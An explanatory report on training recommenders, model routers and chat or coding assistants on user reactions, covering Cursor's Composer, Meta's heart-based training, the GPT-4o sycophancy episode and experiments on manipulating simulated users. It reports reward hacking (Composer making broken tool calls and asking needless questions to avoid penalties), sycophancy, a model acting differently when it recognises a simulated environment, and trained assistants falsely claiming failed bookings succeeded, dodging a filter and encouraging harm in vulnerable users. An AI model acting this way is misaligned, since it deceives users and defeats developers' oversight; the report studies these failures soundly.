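Bayen said the researchers kept the changes small so that people would not notice them and start driving more. This was sensible, but the comparison between days can't show whether it worked. To measure lasting adaptation, Google could keep the new routing in some randomly chosen cities for many months and the ordinary routing in others. With ten cities, five would be compared with five, and roadworks or a change in petrol prices could easily hide an effect of 0.35%.

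An operator could also tune a router by running switchback tests repeatedly, and the tests would then form an outer loop. With one-day periods, they would favour settings that speed up traffic the same day, and changes in where or when people drive would count for almost nothing. Slow harms would also be hard to see, as they are when users are moved to a different arm of an A/B test every day.

### Traffic on residential streets

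A common complaint about navigation apps is that they fill quiet streets with through traffic. Cabannes (2022) concludes in a Berkeley doctoral thesis, *The impact of information-aware routing on road traffic*, that apps using live traffic information changed traffic patterns by spreading congestion through the road network. One would expect this when an app sends each driver down the quickest road, since a side street becomes the quickest whenever the main road is slow enough.

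The ten-city experiment gives more direct evidence that an app's instructions can cause such a shift, because the researchers controlled when the routing changed. In Atlanta, cars moved from the central highway onto a larger number of other roads, mostly around the edge of the region, each of which gained less traffic than the highway lost. The preference for similar types of road should have kept many cars off residential streets. Arora and Kreidieh report that the roads receiving extra cars maintained their speeds, but they give no separate results for residential streets, so the experiment doesn't show how much traffic moved onto them.

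Speed is also a poor measure of harm to residents. Ten extra cars an hour increase traffic by 0.2% on a highway that carries 5,000 an hour, but by 20% on a street that carries 50. The street has plenty of room, so its speeds hardly change, and the average speed across all affected roads will show no harm. Faster cars may even be worse for the people who live there. Counts of vehicles, noise complaints and collisions on residential streets near the selected stretches would be better evidence, if collected over periods long enough for drivers to form new habits.

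The reductions in carbon dioxide are also uncertain. Arora and Kreidieh estimate potential reductions of thousands of tons per city per year, while the SFGate report that Slashdot quotes gives a figure of about 1,000 tons a year, equal to the emissions of some 200 vehicles.

A router that leaves residents out of its reward can harm them without having learned to do so, but one that learned from months of travel times could also learn to harm them. Suppose heavy through traffic on a street leads residents to drive less or persuades the city to remove parking spaces. Through traffic then moves faster, which a reward based on travel time would count as an improvement. Over a long time window, the reward could therefore favour continuing to send heavy traffic down the street. Google's experiment could not have produced this behaviour, because its policy was fixed. Gollapudi and colleagues' algorithm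 is not designed to find it either, because it assumes that each road's response to traffic is unknown but unaffected by the algorithm's own routing.

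## Choosing an AI model for each request

A model router sends each request to one of several language models, and it has to choose before any model has answered. The largest model in a family can cost more than ten times as much to run as the smallest, and many requests don't need it. *Adaptive LLM Routing under Budget Constraints* (Panda, Magazine and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a shop's chatbot, where a small model can tell a customer the opening hours, but a detailed comparison of two phones may need a stronger and more expensive one.

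After the router chooses a model for a request, it gets only bandit feedback, such as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down for that model's answer. Woisetschläger, Mammadli and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Optimal LLM Routing with Limited User Feedback under User Satisfaction Guarantees*, call this one-sided feedback. Users may rate the answers to fewer than 5% of requests.

### A reward for quality, cost and waiting

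Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Route LLMs from Bandit Feedback*, use a simple reward: a weight times the answer's quality, minus another weight times its cost. Bao, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *OrcaRouter*, also subtract something for waiting time and for failures such as badly formatted output. With their default weights, the reward is

reward = quality − 0.4 × cost − 0.3 × waiting time − penalties for failures

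Quality runs from 0 to 1. Cost and waiting time are fractions of maximums that the operator sets. Suppose the maximums are 4 cents and 40 seconds, and a customer asks for the phone comparison.

| Model | Expected quality | Cost | Wait | Expected reward |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Cheap | 0.6 | 0.1 cents | 2 seconds | 0.6 − 0.01 − 0.015 = 0.575 |
| Strong | 0.9 | 2 cents | 20 seconds | 0.9 − 0.2 − 0.15 = 0.55 |

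The router narrowly prefers the cheap model. If waiting didn't count, the strong model would win by 0.70 to 0.59.

Suppose the cheap model answers and the customer clicks thumbs-down. If the operator scores that as zero quality, the reward is −0.025, and the router lowers its estimate for the cheap model on similar requests.

Overpaying is harder to notice than a poor answer. If the strong model answers and gets a thumbs-up, the reward is 0.65. The cheap model might have satisfied the same customer and earned 0.975, but the logs would contain no evidence of it. Without exploration, the router can keep choosing the expensive model indefinitely.

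### Three ways to learn the choice

#### PILOT: starting from people's preferences

PILOT, a router by Panda and colleagues, starts with votes from a public website where people compare answers from two models. It uses the votes to place requests and models in a shared mathematical space, with each model close to the kinds of request on which people preferred it. It then refines the models' positions with LinUCB, using a good-or-bad rating of the chosen model's answer to each request. For a closely related algorithm, the researchers prove that starting with learned estimates lowers the upper bound on regret if those estimates are closer to the true values than zeros would be.

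PILOT's evaluation used RouterBench, a collection of stored answers from 11 models to about 36,500 test questions. For each question, PILOT received only the score of the model it chose. It learned on one part of the data, then stopped exploring and chose models for the rest under a spending limit. It achieved 93% of GPT-4's performance at 25% of the cost.

Those models are now several generations old, and the saving depends on the prices and abilities of the models available. The simulation also supplied a score for every answer PILOT chose, which real users would not. Learning had no spending limit, so the test doesn't show what exploration would cost an operator with a fixed budget.

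#### OrcaRouter: scoring every model first

OrcaRouter starts with feedback on every candidate model. Before launch, its developers run all the candidates on a set of training prompts, score the answers, and fit a separate linear model to each candidate's rewards. After launch, the operator can freeze the router or let it keep learning with LinUCB, using feedback only on the model it selects for each request.

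Bao and colleagues compared several versions on RouterArena, a benchmark of 8,400 queries whose score combines accuracy and cost. Four versions started without offline scores and learned only from the chosen model's results. They scored between 69.8 and 70.7. Sending every request to one cheap model, DeepSeek-chat, scored 70.3, so learning from scratch gained almost nothing. The version with offline scores reached 72.1, which put it second on the public leaderboard in May 2026. A router that always made the best choice would have scored 80.7.

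OrcaRouter answered 75.5% of the questions correctly, compared with 70.3% for DeepSeek-chat alone, but it cost ten times as much ($1.00 per thousand queries, up from $0.10).

Bao and colleagues froze the router for this test, so its leaderboard position does not measure how well it learns from live traffic. The benchmark results also left out waiting time. In a separate check, rewording a prompt changed the chosen model 16.7% of the time. A rule for near-ties cut this to 2.4% but lowered the benchmark score by 0.86 points.

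#### SLARouter: meeting a satisfaction target

Woisetschläger and colleagues' SLARouter needs no scores before launch. The operator sets a target, such as satisfying 90% of requests, and the router looks for the cheapest way to meet it:

1. At request t, it picks a model at random with probability min(1, c/t^(1/4)), where c sets the amount of exploration. With c = 1, the probability is 10% at request 10,000 and about 3% at request one million.
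2. Any ratings of these random choices train a predictor, which estimates each model's chance of satisfying a given request.
3. For all other requests, the router picks the model with the lowest value of V × cost + Q × (target − predicted satisfaction). V sets the importance of cost, and Q is a running total of how far the service has fallen short.
4. With a 90% target, Q rises by 0.9 after a dissatisfied rating and falls by 0.1 after a satisfied one, but never below zero. If the user gives no rating, the router uses its own prediction instead.

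When Q is zero, the router picks the cheapest model. Suppose V is 1, costs are in cents, and the two models from the phone example have a 60% and a 90% chance of satisfying the customer. The router then switches to the strong model once Q passes about 6.3, which takes eight dissatisfied ratings in a row.

With c = 1, the router would make about 42,000 random choices in its first million requests. If users rated 5% of the resulting answers, the router would have about 2,100 ratings to learn from, divided among all the models. Woisetschläger and colleagues therefore also allow another language model to judge answers that users don't rate.

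On benchmarks, SLARouter cut operating costs by a factor of up to 2.2 compared with existing methods. Its guarantee depends on an accurate predictor, and the analysis assumes that ratings are a random sample of users' opinions, which real ratings may not be. For example, if 80% of users are satisfied but only 2% of them leave a rating, compared with 8% of dissatisfied users, half of all ratings will be negative. The router will then spend too much on strong models. If dissatisfied users instead leave without rating anything, it will spend too little.

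None of these benchmark tests included people who wait for answers, stop using the service, or change what they ask because an earlier answer was poor, as users of live services do.

### The GPT-5 router

OpenAI launched the best-known live router in ChatGPT with GPT-5 in August 2025. It chose between a fast model and a slower one that reasons through a problem before answering. OpenAI wrote that the router considered the type and complexity of the conversation, the tools it needed, and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". The router was "continuously trained on real signals", including when users switched models, how often they preferred responses, and measured correctness. OpenAI's description does not cover how these signals were weighted or how the router explored.

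The router was meant to replace a confusing menu of models, but OpenAI soon gave users back some of their choices. The day after the launch, 9to5Mac (2025) reported that ChatGPT would show which type of model had answered and let people choose. OpenAI then let users switch between "Auto", "Fast" and "Thinking" modes, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT users can now toggle Auto, Fast, and Thinking modes*.

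Manual controls can also help a router learn. When a person gets a fast answer and then asks the same question in Thinking mode, the router can compare the two results, whereas it normally sees only the result of the option it chose. But people who know enough to switch may not be typical users, and some may switch out of curiosity rather than dissatisfaction.

Shortly after the launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that use of reasoning models had risen from under 1% to 7% among free users and from 7% to 24% among Plus subscribers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*. The figures show that automatic routing changed which models people used, but not that training on users' reactions caused the increase. Even a fixed rule would have sent some requests to reasoning models for people who never opened the menu.

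#### Why OpenAI withdrew it from most users

In December 2025, OpenAI removed automatic switching for users of its free plan and its $5-a-month Go plan. These users then got the fast model, GPT-5.2 Instant, unless they selected reasoning themselves. OpenAI wrote in its release note, which Devicebase reproduces, that the change was meant "to maximize choice".

A WIRED article, reprinted by AI News as *OpenAI Rolls Back ChatGPT’s Model Router System for Most Users* (2025), reported other possible reasons. An unnamed source said the router had reduced ChatGPT's daily users. Reasoning models could take minutes to answer, and they cost OpenAI more to run. OpenAI, which kept the router for Plus and Pro subscribers, told WIRED that free and Go users preferred the standard chat experience and that it might bring the router back for them once the technology improved.

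The public evidence isn't enough to separate the effects of cost, waiting and preference. The claim about daily users comes from one anonymous source, with no figures or description of an experiment. If it is true, the router failed on a measure that was not among the training signals OpenAI had named. People can rate the answers a router chooses highly and still be less likely to return because they dislike the wait.

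When managers drop a router because daily use is falling, that is also selection by an outer loop. Repeated, such decisions could favour routers that bring people back over those that give the most accurate answers. OpenAI's decision is a single case, and there is no public evidence that its router learned to influence whether people returned.

### How ChatGPT chooses models in late 2026

Automatic routing continued after the withdrawal but became less prominent. In March 2026, OpenAI moved the automatic option into a settings menu, according to its *ChatGPT release notes* (2026). In mid-2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT* still described the default as an "auto-switching system" that could move a difficult request from Instant to Thinking. Users could turn off this switching.

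By early December, ChatGPT relied mainly on the user's subscription and manual choices to decide how to handle each request. OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* describes a control that lets paying users set how much the system reasons. Free and Go users get a smaller model, Luna, and can press a "Think" button for harder questions. The button makes Luna reason for longer but does not send the request to a stronger model.

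ChatGPT still makes some choices automatically. Business customers have a setting that lets it add thinking when Instant is selected, and the service may switch people to another model when they reach a usage limit. In April, OpenAI introduced "Fast answers", which give quicker responses to common questions when ChatGPT has a high-confidence answer ready. It is unclear from the public descriptions whether any of these features learn from users' reactions.

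### Effects beyond the single answer

#### What people learn to ask

Routing could change which requests people make. Suppose 80 of every 100 requests are easy and 20 are hard, and a cheap model satisfies 95% of the easy ones but only half of the hard ones. Overall satisfaction is 86%. If disappointed users then stop making half of the hard requests, 90 requests remain and satisfaction rises to 90%.

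The model is no better, but a router with a 90% target would now count it as good enough. SLARouter's proof does not cover this case because it assumes that each request comes independently from an unchanging mix.

This example is hypothetical, and no public study has measured such a change in ChatGPT users. If waiting caused the reported fall in daily use, that would be a related effect, but the fall doesn't show that people asked different questions.

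#### Which models people encounter

Altman's figures show that a router can introduce many people to reasoning models they had not been using. This may also change what they expect from AI, though that is only an inference. Someone who only gets quick answers may conclude that the service can't handle difficult work, while someone who often has to wait may stop using it for simple questions. In August 2026, OpenAI said it was making the tone and behaviour of Instant and Thinking more alike, so that extra effort would not feel like a switch to a different model. This could make the service more pleasant to use, but people may find it harder to tell which system produced a poor answer.

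If a router chooses among several companies' models, the companies might tune their models for the types of request that bring them traffic, much as creators adapt to a recommender. None of the three router studies tested this.

#### Computing load

Reasoning models cost more to run, but OpenAI has not published how much computing its router added. If a reasoning answer takes ten times as much computing as a fast one, and reasoning's share of requests rises from 1% to 7%, total computing rises by about 50%. Altman's percentages may not be shares of requests, so this calculation only illustrates how a small change in routing can have a large effect on total computing.

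If capacity is limited, those extra computations could also slow down other people's answers or lead to tighter usage limits. A reward that counts only the current request's cost and waiting time would leave out the delay that request causes for others.

#### People in distress

The Decoder reports that the GPT-5 router also sent conversations showing signs of psychological distress to models better suited to handle them, and that free and Go users lost this protection when OpenAI withdrew the router. OpenAI justified the change by saying that GPT-5.2 Instant now did better on safety tests. The Decoder adds that the model matched or beat reasoning models on most of these tests, including those for mental health and emotional reliance.

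This is evidence of how the models answer test prompts, not of what happened to vulnerable users after the change. The comparison also has to be repeated whenever the default model changes. The Chinese news site 华尔街见闻, in *GPT-6今起免费用，拒答变少，话变多了* (2026), reports that the model for free users scored 0.734 on OpenAI's emotional-reliance test for under-18s in October 2026, down from 0.927 for its predecessor.

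Ordinary user ratings would be a poor way to learn which model should handle conversations with people in distress. If one request in a thousand came from someone in distress and users rated 5% of responses, a million requests would produce only about 50 relevant ratings. People in crisis may be even less likely to leave a rating, and they may rate a comforting answer highly even if it doesn't help them.

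## Chat and coding assistants trained on user reactions

A router uses people's reactions to choose which model will answer a user. Developers can also use those reactions to train the model that writes the answers. This gives the system far more actions to explore, because every possible answer is a separate action.

### Sampling as exploration

When developers train a language model on people's reactions, the randomness in its answers serves as exploration, because training can reinforce only answers that the model produces. Suppose an assistant opens 1% of its answers about business ideas with praise, and people give those answers a thumbs-up more often than the others. Training makes praise more probable, so the next version uses it more and receives more ratings of it, even if nobody planned to test praise.

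Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, uses this method for Tab, a feature that suggests a programmer's next edit. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a simplified version of the reward: 0.75 if the programmer accepts a suggestion, −0.25 if they reject it, and 0 if Tab shows nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for showing a suggestion is

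0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so showing it pays only when p is above 25%. The trained version made 21% fewer suggestions than the one before, and programmers accepted a 28% larger share of them. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed, and the main benefit was fewer unwanted ones. Cursor needed 1.5 to 2 hours to release each version and collect reactions for the next training step.

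Systems have less room to explore with live users than in simulations. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, engineers from Cursor and its supplier Fireworks explain that a model can attempt the same simulated task 16 or 128 times, which makes it easy to compare good attempts with bad ones. A real programmer reacts to a single attempt, and a bad one wastes their time. The model also has to be good before live training starts, because few people would use a bad model and give feedback.

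### Composer: a new version every five hours

Composer is Cursor's coding agent, which edits files and runs commands at a programmer's request. In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, described how Cursor trains it on live use:

1. Programmers use the current version, and Cursor collects billions of tokens from these interactions.
2. Software converts the programmers' responses into rewards.
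3. Training adjusts the model's weights to raise the reward.
4. Automated tests check that the new version has not become worse in some unexpected way.
5. If it passes, Cursor releases it and the cycle starts again.

The whole cycle takes about five hours. In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, the share of its edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and waiting time fell by 10.3%. The engineers do not say how long the test ran or how many people it included, so it is hard to tell how reliable the smaller changes are.

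SpaceX has since bought the company, as Cursor (2026) announced in August. The editor is now called Grok Build, according to *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (Bonifacic, 2026).

#### Broken tool calls

Composer uses tools to read files and run commands. At first, Cursor discarded any training example in which Composer had called a tool incorrectly. Composer learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because a discarded example gave it no negative reward.

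Broken calls can become more common even though training never rewards them. Suppose that on a hard task, the model makes a genuine attempt 98% of the time and a broken call 2% of the time. If most genuine attempts fail, training makes them less probable, and because the probabilities must add up to 100%, broken calls become more probable. Cursor solved the problem by counting broken calls as negative examples.

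#### Needless questions

Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, so it could avoid a penalty by not writing code. Suppose a good edit earns 1, a bad one earns −1 and a question earns 0. An edit with a 40% chance of being good then earns −0.2 on average, so asking a question has a higher expected reward. If the programmer's reply leaves that chance below 50%, asking another question is still better.

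Tab's reward is also zero when it makes no suggestion, but the engineers wanted Tab to make fewer suggestions. Programmers who ask Composer for a change, however, want it to edit the code. When monitoring showed that Composer was making fewer edits, Jackson and colleagues adjusted the reward to stop the decline.

These are two clear cases of a deployed system learning reward hacking from live use. In both, Composer avoided a penalty without changing what programmers wanted or how they worked.

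### Do real users expose cheating?

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a bigger risk in live training than in simulations, but is also more likely to be caught. A model that cheats in a simulation just gets a higher score, whereas real users will object if their work isn't done. Some support for this view comes from Cursor's research lead, who told Sequoia Capital that a model can sometimes recognise a simulated environment and use tricks there that it doesn't use in production, a problem that training on real work avoids.

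However, the argument assumes that the reward captures what users want, and both of Composer's hacks arose because it did not. Programmers could see that they were getting questions instead of edits, but the reward did not penalise this, so engineers monitoring the system had to correct it. Engineers can also catch cheating without users, as when Cursor reported reward hacking in the simulated tasks it used to train a later version, Composer 2.5.

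The argument is weakest for failures that users don't notice. Suppose Composer writes a login page that works but has a security flaw. The programmer keeps the code, so Composer is rewarded for it as a success. Composer usually gets its feedback within an hour, but it could take months for anyone to discover the flaw.

People can be satisfied with advice that harms them. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026) describes an experiment by Sabour and colleagues in which AI advisers had a hidden objective. People's odds of choosing an inferior option rose five- to eightfold, yet they rated the advisers as helpful. The experiment shows that ratings may fail to expose such advisers. It does not show that training on ratings would produce them, because the researchers supplied the objective.

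Users who notice a problem may not know its cause. In *Extreme fluctuations in Composer 2 performance* (2026), a Cursor user complained that the model kept going in circles and blamed the frequent updates, but said this was only a guess.

### Meta's training on heart reactions

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained versions of the Meta AI chatbot to earn more of the heart emojis that users can leave on its messages. They chose hearts partly because people who left them were more likely to still be using the chatbot 8 to 14 days after their first day, a link that was stronger for hearts than for thumbs-up ratings. The researchers controlled for how much people used the chatbot on their first day, but people who leave hearts may simply like it more to begin with, so the correlation doesn't show that earning more hearts would bring more people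 back.

About 0.1% of messages received a heart. A style that appeared in 1% of a million messages would get about ten hearts, too few to judge it reliably. The researchers therefore trained a second model on a million past messages to predict how likely a message was to receive a heart. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its average predictions correlated at 0.95 with the changes in hearts that Meta saw in live tests.

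This predictor replaced users during training. The chatbot wrote four answers to each prompt, and training favoured the one the predictor scored highest. Users therefore did not see most of the exploration, which happened before Meta tested the finished versions on them. Other parts of the training rewarded helpfulness and safety, with weights of 0.7 and 0.3. The researchers compared three versions that differed only in the weight given to hearts.

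| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Hearts per million messages | 1,000 | 1,097 | 1,280 |
| Change in helpfulness score | – | −4% | −16% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The researchers calculated that the 28% increase in the aggressive version is very unlikely to be due to chance. The moderate version's gain is much less certain, with a 95% confidence interval of 7 to 187 extra hearts per million. That interval may be too narrow, because the calculation treats messages as independent even though one person can send many.

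#### Learning to say goodbye

People often leave a heart when a conversation ends, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The predictor learned this association, and training then taught the chatbot to end conversations. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. The aggressive version sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to someone who had typed "ok" or something unintelligible.

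The goodbyes probably account for little of the increase in hearts. The aggressive version used "bye" in about 21,000 more messages per million. If each had twice the usual 0.1% chance of a heart, they would add about 21 hearts per million, out of the 280 gained. The researchers found that the most visible change was a more cheerful tone, and the largest gains came in role-play, relationship support and companionship. The predictor was poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones, so a warm but wrong answer could score well.

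The three versions differed only in the weight on hearts, so the experiment is strong evidence that training on this reward caused the change in behaviour. It doesn't show that the chatbot changed its users' preferences. Han and colleagues report no effect on whether people came back, although that was one of the reasons for choosing hearts. They suggest that the goodbyes may have reduced long-term use.

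### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out a GPT-4o update that made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic, meaning too ready to flatter people and agree with them. By then, OpenAI had released only five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness in about a year. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

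A small change in weights can have a large effect. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses the usual form of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which training raises a learned reward but also penalises the model for moving away from its original behaviour. If training finds the best balance between the two, the odds of an agreeable answer over a frank one become

new odds = old odds × exp[(reward for agreeable answer − reward for frank answer)/β]

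where β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose a model gives agreeable answers 20% of the time and β is 0.05. The main reward favours frank answers by 0.2, and users' ratings favour agreeable ones by 0.5. If the ratings have a weight of 0.2, frank answers are ahead by 0.1 overall, and the share of agreeable answers falls to about 3%. If the weight is 0.6, agreeable answers are ahead by 0.1, and their share rises to about 65%. OpenAI has not published its actual weights.

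#### The decision to release it

Before the release, the new version generally did well on OpenAI's automated tests, and users in a small A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead. Users immediately complained about the sycophancy, which the A/B test had missed. Two days after the rollout finished, OpenAI changed the model's instructions, and the next day it began restoring an earlier version.

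OpenAI lists ratings, side-by-side preferences and "usage patterns" among the measures it uses in A/B tests. In the New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report that the company tested a handful of candidate versions of ChatGPT. Four employees told them that users preferred the answers of one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone warned that HH was too prone to prolonging conversations, but OpenAI gave more weight to the test results and chose HH.

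If this account is right, an outer loop helped select the sycophantic version. Training used people's immediate ratings, while the choice between finished models also depended on whether people returned. This was a single choice among a few candidates that also differed in other ways, including science and coding ability, so we can't tell how much of the increase in return visits came from flattery.

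The rollback also solved only part of the problem. Sam Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, these included the March version that OpenAI had just restored.

#### What long-term satisfaction would reward

OpenAI wrote in its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would now "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". It did not say how it would measure this. Experts quoted by Fortune (2025) doubted there was an easy fix for sycophancy.

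Collecting feedback over a longer period can help correct flattery that people come to regret. Suppose someone asks whether to open a café that serves soggy cereal, an idea that ChatGPT told one user "has potential". Encouragement may get a thumbs-up that day, but if the person opens the café and loses their savings, a rating six months later could count against the advice. This works only if the person still uses the service and connects the loss with what the assistant said.

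However, a longer window also rewards an assistant for making people depend on it, because later visits now count. Someone who has come to rely on constant reassurance may return every day and say they are satisfied. The effect of lengthening the window therefore depends on what is measured. Asking people months later whether particular advice turned out well would penalise some harmful flattery, whereas counting return visits could reward it.

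OpenAI continued to pay attention to return visits. In November 2025, Hill and Valentino-DeVries quoted a spokesperson saying that people returning "shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to". They also reported that an October memo to staff set a goal of raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year, after the head of ChatGPT told employees that the newer, safer version wasn't connecting with users. Their reporting is evidence of a company goal, but it does not show that OpenAI trained a model directly on return visits.

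Return visits are a doubtful measure of benefit. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed another 981 people for a month. Those who used ChatGPT the most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may have harmed them, or people who were already struggling may have used it more, but neither explanation makes frequent use a sign of benefit.

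Sycophancy may also change whose feedback a company receives. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) examines how people discuss sycophancy. Some stopped conversing with the assistant and used it only for practical tasks, and one wrote that lonely people come to accept the flattery. If people who dislike flattery chat less, a growing share of the ratings will come from people who like it or have got used to it, which would raise the average rating even if no individual user became more satisfied.

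### Targeted manipulation of simulated users

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when a model is trained on user ratings and some users reward harmful answers. The starting model was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already had safety training, and other language models played the users. In each round, the assistant talked to these simulated users, and training then made its highest-rated answers more probable and its lowest-rated answers less probable. The only exploration was random sampling of answers.

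The researchers built four settings:

- **Therapy talk:** users say they want to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and give good ratings to encouragement. The assistant learned to encourage them.
- **Booking help:** the assistant tries to book a ticket, but the booking tool returns an error that the user can't see. The assistant learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip.
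- **Advice on an action:** users are unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Those who do it enjoy it at first and may give better ratings later in the conversation. The assistant learned to leave out the risks, which made users more likely to go ahead.
- **Political questions:** users reveal their opinions in their questions. The assistant learned to agree strongly, even with extreme views.

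Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training, although in most settings the original model rarely showed it. The assistant comes closest to changing the user for reward in the advice setting, because its first answer affects what the user does, which affects later ratings. The researchers acknowledge that this setting is unrealistic.

#### Singling out vulnerable users

In the first experiments, every simulated user rewarded harmful answers. The researchers then changed the therapy setting so that the only users who did were those whose background descriptions suggested that they were gullible or depended heavily on the chatbot. Even when these people made up 2% of users, the assistant learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It didn't need to be told that they were gullible, since other differences between the groups were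 enough to tell them apart.

This pattern earns the most reward because each group gets the answers it rates highly. It also makes the harm hard to see in an average, so the manipulative version could win an A/B test of overall satisfaction. The risk is lower with paid raters because the model normally has no information about the person who will judge its answer, whereas users reveal a lot about themselves as they talk.

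Real vulnerable groups may be smaller than 2%. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT users showed possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to it, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. With 800 million weekly users, that would be about 1.2 million people.

#### Filters and safety training

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. The first, mixing ordinary safety examples into each round of training, had little effect on the harmful behaviour, even when these examples made up 75% of the data.

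The second approach used another model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove harmful conversations before training. The researchers tried several versions of this filter, including one that turned the removed conversations into negative examples. Filtering often reduced harm, but no version worked best in every setting. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the assistant from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the assistant learned to raise doubts about the trip instead, for example by mentioning bad weather in New York, which the filter was less likely to recognise as harmful. In the therapy and political settings, the filter removed most of the obviously harmful conversations, but the assistant still learned harmful behaviour from borderline ones.

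Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often failed to detect the problem. When only 2% of users were vulnerable, the trained model scored the same as the original. Adding safety examples improved the test scores but left much of the harm in place, so a developer who relied on these tests might wrongly conclude that the examples had fixed the problem.

These results show that ordinary training can teach a model to find and exploit vulnerable users when their ratings reward it. They don't show how many real people would give such ratings, because the researchers designed the settings to reward harmful answers. The GPT-4o update partly supports these results, since real ratings did seem to favour agreeable answers, but OpenAI did not report that the model had learned to single out vulnerable people.

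### Later experiments and longer loops

More recent work suggests that the results depend heavily on what training rewards. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) studied models that had a reason to deceive people but no instruction to do so. Training that favoured a company's interests did not significantly increase how often the models deceived people, while training that favoured honesty reduced it. The paper also found that training can change how well deception works without changing how often it happens, an effect that counting lies would not detect. The experiments covered only a few open models, adjusted a small part of each, and did not train on users' ratings, so they do not directly contradict Williams and colleagues.

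*The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* proposes learning from people's follow-up messages, and from a reward model that takes account of each user's long-term history with the assistant. In tests based on real conversations, both methods improved personalisation and instruction following. A follow-up such as "that's not what I asked for" gives the model far more information than a thumbs-down. But a long history could help a model recognise which people respond well to flattery, a risk that Williams and colleagues' results make plausible.

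It is still unclear whether longer conversations would lead to more manipulation. Williams and colleagues mostly trained on conversations of one or two steps. With up to ten, training became unstable, and harmful behaviour did not increase significantly compared with the shorter conversations. They attribute this to their weak training method and expect better methods to make manipulation more effective.

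Cursor expects to wait longer for user feedback as Composer takes on tasks that run for hours. Jackson and colleagues point out that programmers will respond less often but will judge a finished piece of work instead of a single edit. Judging finished work could expose mistakes that a quick reaction misses, but training will be harder because one reaction may have to cover hundreds of separate decisions.

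## Ways to limit what exploration can change

Replacing a bad policy does not undo all its effects. OpenAI began restoring an earlier version of ChatGPT within days of the sycophantic update, but the rollback could not reverse anything users had already done because of the model's flattery. Much of the theory of exploration assumes that a learner can recover from any mistake, so it leaves out this problem.

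### When every mistake can be undone

Jaksch, Ortner and Auer proved one of the best-known guarantees for full reinforcement learning. Their algorithm, UCRL2, which Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010) present in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, extends the optimism of upper confidence bounds to whole policies:

1. From the data so far, it estimates the reward of each action in each state and the chance of each next state, with a margin of error around every estimate.
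2. Among all the models of the environment that fit within those margins, it finds the one that promises the highest reward.
3. It follows the best policy for that model until it has doubled its experience of some action in some state, then starts again.

If rewards lie between 0 and 1, then with probability at least 1 − δ the regret after T steps is at most

34 × D × S × √(A × T × log(T/δ))

Here S is the number of states and A is the number of actions in each. D, the diameter, is the average number of steps the fastest policy needs to get from one state to another, for the pair of states where that average is largest.

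Suppose a service models one customer with two states, subscribed and cancelled, and has two actions in each. If winning back a cancelled customer takes 30 days on average, D is 30. The guarantee is loose even then. With δ = 0.05, the learner needs about 180 million steps before the limit on average regret falls below 1, the maximum possible loss per step. The algorithm may do much better in practice, but if D is ten times as large, the same guarantee requires roughly 100 times as many steps.

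If customers who cancel never come back, D is infinite and the formula gives no guarantee. Suppose the usual offer earns 0.5 a day, and an untested hard-sell offer either earns 0.6 a day or makes the customer leave for good. A system that never tests the hard-sell offer may lose 0.1 a day forever, and a system that tests it once may lose 0.5 a day forever. No algorithm can rule out both losses without further information. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) calls this the "Heaven or Hell" problem.

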